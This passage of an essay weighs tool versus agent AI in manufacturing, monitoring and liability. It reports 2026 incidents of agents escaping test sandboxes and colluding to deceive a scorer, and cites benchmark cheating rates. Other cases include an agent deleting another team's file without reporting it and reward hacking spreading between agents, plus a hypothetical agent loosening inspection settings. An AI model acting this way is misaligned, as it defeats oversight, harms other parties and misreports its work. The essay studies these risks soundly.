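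*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, makes the different objection that people wouldn't stick to tools even if tools were safe. Part of the argument is economic. If a person's check takes a share h of a process's time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. Suppose a scheduler takes one minute to work out a change and the planner takes three to check it. Her share is 75%, so even an infinitely fast computer would make the process only a third faster, while removing her check would make it four times as fast. As the computer gets faster, her share grows, and so does the company's gain from removing her check.

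This argument is persuasive for small, frequent decisions like the 240 changes in a shift. But if a change occupies a press for six hours, her three minutes are less than 1% of the total, and a company would save almost nothing by leaving her out. Expensive decisions are often this slow, and they are also the ones most worth checking. So in manufacturing, at least, the economic pressure to remove the human is weakest where a human check is most valuable. In share trading, however, which is Gwern's main example, large sums can depend on a few thousandths of a second.

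Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can do whatever a tool does by not acting, and can also choose which data to collect. A program that only reads old production logs may be unable to tell whether heat or pressure is causing dents, while one that can vary the two separately will soon find out. That is a good reason to let software run experiments, but not necessarily to let it run the plant, since a company could confine the experiments to a simulation or a test batch.

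Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, and experience in industry supports this. Assistance was the most common purpose of the industrial agents that Henkel and colleagues surveyed, and the developers of the power-plant assistant gave their model less to do over time. Gwern also repeats an old joke in which the factory of the future employs a man and a dog, with the dog there to keep the man away from the controls.

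### Services and scientists

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) rejected the picture of advanced AI as a single mind with a goal, which researchers had borrowed from idealised models of human decision-makers. Drexler expected general intelligence to come from many AI services, each doing a limited job with limited resources. One service might design a part, another test the design and a third look for faults in the test, without any of them needing an aim beyond its own job.

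Factories already work like this when they keep inspection separate from production. If one service ran the press and another ran the camera, the press service couldn't get cracked parts through inspection by changing a setting. The weakness is coordination, because somebody has to decide which services to use and in what order. If a company gives that job to an AI agent, as in Zhang's Agent Manufacturing, an agent again controls the services. The services may also run on the same foundation model and share its faults.

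*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that fit the data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Developers would train it to describe the world accurately and would not reward it for what happens after people hear its answers, so it should have no incentive to mislead them.

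Besides helping with research, such a system could guard other AI systems. Before an agent changed the camera's settings, the guard would estimate the probability that the change would let a cracked part through. If the estimate was 30% and the company's limit was 1%, the guard would block the change. This improves on Karnofsky's version because it addresses whether the adviser is honest as well as whether it can act. But it is a research programme, and it depends on the disputed claim that developers can train a very capable system that has no aims. People would also have to define harm and choose the limit, so a smaller form of Wiener's problem of stating the purpose correctly would remain. For example, a guard whose definition of harm left out wasted material would approve the bottle factory.

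### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this debate puts too much weight on the nature of the machine. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganize their buildings and work to suit it. They expect people to stay in control of AI through similarly undramatic measures. Companies would give each system only the access it needs, monitor it, install automatic shut-offs and audit the results. Law and insurance would encourage them to do so. More and more human work would consist of controlling AI.

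They reply to stories like that of the bottle factory by arguing that a company tries a system on less important decisions before letting it make important ones. A system that took instructions so literally would fail those trials, and the company would not trust it with more. They also argue that no model is safe or unsafe by itself, because the harm it can do depends on where people use it. Robot safety engineers reached the same conclusion when they stopped certifying "collaborative robots" and began to assess whole applications.

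The argument is strong on the pace of change in industry, where many firms still type in their production data by hand. It is also right that people can keep control without approving every action. Its weak point is the early trial. A trial screens out systems that perform badly, but an agent that has learned to get passing scores may do very well. If the factory tests its agent for a month and counts the parts that pass inspection, an agent that loosens the camera's settings will get the best result.

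Institutions also have to use the controls they have. In the summer of 2026, a monitoring system at a leading AI company worked and staff received its warning, but a serious incident still followed.

### What agents have done in tests

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages while they looked for ways to deceive the program that scored the test. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. The staff on call were formally on the loop. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they decided that they didn't need to stop the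 test.

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six were affected, or about one in 23,500, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. Some incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months.

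*Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026) explains that Anthropic had told its models the environment was sealed, but a configuration error had left it open to the internet. The models were doing the exercise they had been set, with false information about where they were. According to *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026), the company called this a failure of containment but admitted that the models' conduct fell short of ideal. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, crossed a boundary in pursuit of a score, which makes theirs the clearer case against the industrial premise. However, OpenAI had instructed the model to pursue advanced attacks, as SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* points out, and nobody gives a scheduling agent that instruction.

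*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios involving more ordinary work. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, defeating the point of a task and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

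| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The most useful result is the variation between models. Cheating rates range from 8.0% to 62.8% even among models from a single company, so cheating isn't a fixed property of AI agents, and developers can probably do a good deal to reduce it. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But even an agent that cheated in only 0.8% of tasks would do so about twice in a shift of 240 tasks. The true figure for a factory could be much lower or higher, depending on how many tasks offer an opportunity to cheat. The estimates are also imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%,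 Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

None of this shows that agents have secret ambitions. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying that a model meant to deceive anyone. In a note, the US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes between violating the intention of a test's designers and violating a user's instructions. An agent that uses a loophole may have violated only the designers' intention. But *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention, 25 of which combined overreach with some form of deception. The catalogue covers only known cases, so it can't show how common such behaviour is.

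Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

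These results raise a difficulty for Drexler's services and for any factory whose agents learn from a shared log. An engineer who catches an agent loosening the camera's settings would naturally record the incident as a warning, but Vaid's experiments suggest she should keep the entry away from the other agents.

### How closely people watch

Whether anyone catches such behaviour depends partly on how people supervise agents in daily use. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) mostly covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners.

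So people still pay attention as they gain confidence, but they move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is the move from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The figures don't show whether users interrupted the right actions, and an interruption may only mean that a user changed her mind. The agent also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That helps when the instructions are unclear, but an agent that has found a way to fool the test has no obvious reason to ask.

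Programmers can check and undo an agent's work more easily than most factory staff can, because they can read what it wrote, run it and restore the previous version. In Anthropic's sample of agents' actions across many uses, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Cutting metal, pouring glass and telling a customer that her parts will be late are hard to undo, so a factory planner who copied the programmers' habits would take a larger risk.

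Factories have some advantages in limiting and checking agents. The agents in the July incidents had powerful software tools and could reach many computers, while a factory's scheduling agent may have only a dozen permitted commands, and a robot arm can keep its separate safety controller. Physical results are also harder to fake than a test score, because anyone can count 200 parts on a pallet. But factories rely on measurements for results that are difficult to check by looking, such as the strength of a weld or whether a technician replaced a bearing. An agent that can influence both the work and its measurement has the same opportunity to fake results as the agents in the tests. The practical precaution is to separate control of the two, just as accountants don't let the person who spends the money also keep the books.

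### Who answers for a result nobody intended

Suppose the agent did loosen the camera's settings, and 14 of the 200 parts were cracked. One of them broke in the customer's machine and injured a worker. The manager's request was reasonable, the planner had approved "camera recalibration" as one of 240 changes that day, and the model's developer had never heard of the factory.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this kind of situation in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. With a conventional machine, the manufacturer or the operator usually meets that condition. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither could have predicted. It would then be unjust to blame them and pointless to blame the machine, so nobody is responsible. Matthias thought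 that society would have to accept this gap or give up such machines, and he didn't consider giving them up realistic.

His argument depends on a demanding standard of prediction. A dog's owner can't predict when or whom it will bite, but she knows that dogs bite, so people reasonably blame her if she leaves it alone with a toddler. In 2004 a manager might honestly have said that nobody could expect software to tamper with an inspection. That excuse has become much weaker since Gray Swan and others began publishing how often agents cheat. The company couldn't have foreseen this particular change to the camera, but it could have foreseen that an agent in charge of both production and inspection might tamper with the inspection.

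Lawyers reply more simply that the law can make a company pay whether or not anyone was at fault. Employers and manufacturers have long been liable for some accidents on these terms. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive explicitly extends manufacturers' liability to software, including AI, for products sold from 9 December 2026. The injured worker would have to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless.

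This closes the gap in compensation for the injury, but the directive doesn't cover the customer's lost profits or property used only for business. Recovering those losses depends on contracts, and an AI supplier's terms may leave a small manufacturer with most of the bill. Payment also doesn't settle who acted wrongly. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, separates blame from the duty to explain what happened and the duty to prevent it from happening again. An insurer can compensate the worker without anybody finding out why the camera let the part through.

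Matthias worried that nobody would take the blame, whereas the anthropologist Madeleine Elish worried that it would fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she describes how the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure despite having had little control over what it did. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

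One of the accidents Elish discusses happened in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at a phone. Investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture, and the company had disabled the car's original emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was at fault, but Uber had designed a job of watching a machine that usually needed no help, which people are known to do badly.

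Making firms liable doesn't stop them from blaming their employees. The factory can compensate the injured worker and still dismiss the planner, using her logged approval as evidence. How much blame she deserves depends on what she could have known and done. The staff who received OpenAI's warning had information and the authority to stop the test, so it is fair to ask them why they didn't, even if the decision looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time. The planner had two minutes to review each change and a label that read "camera recalibration". Before the company blames her, it should have to show that she could have seen from her screen what the change would do.
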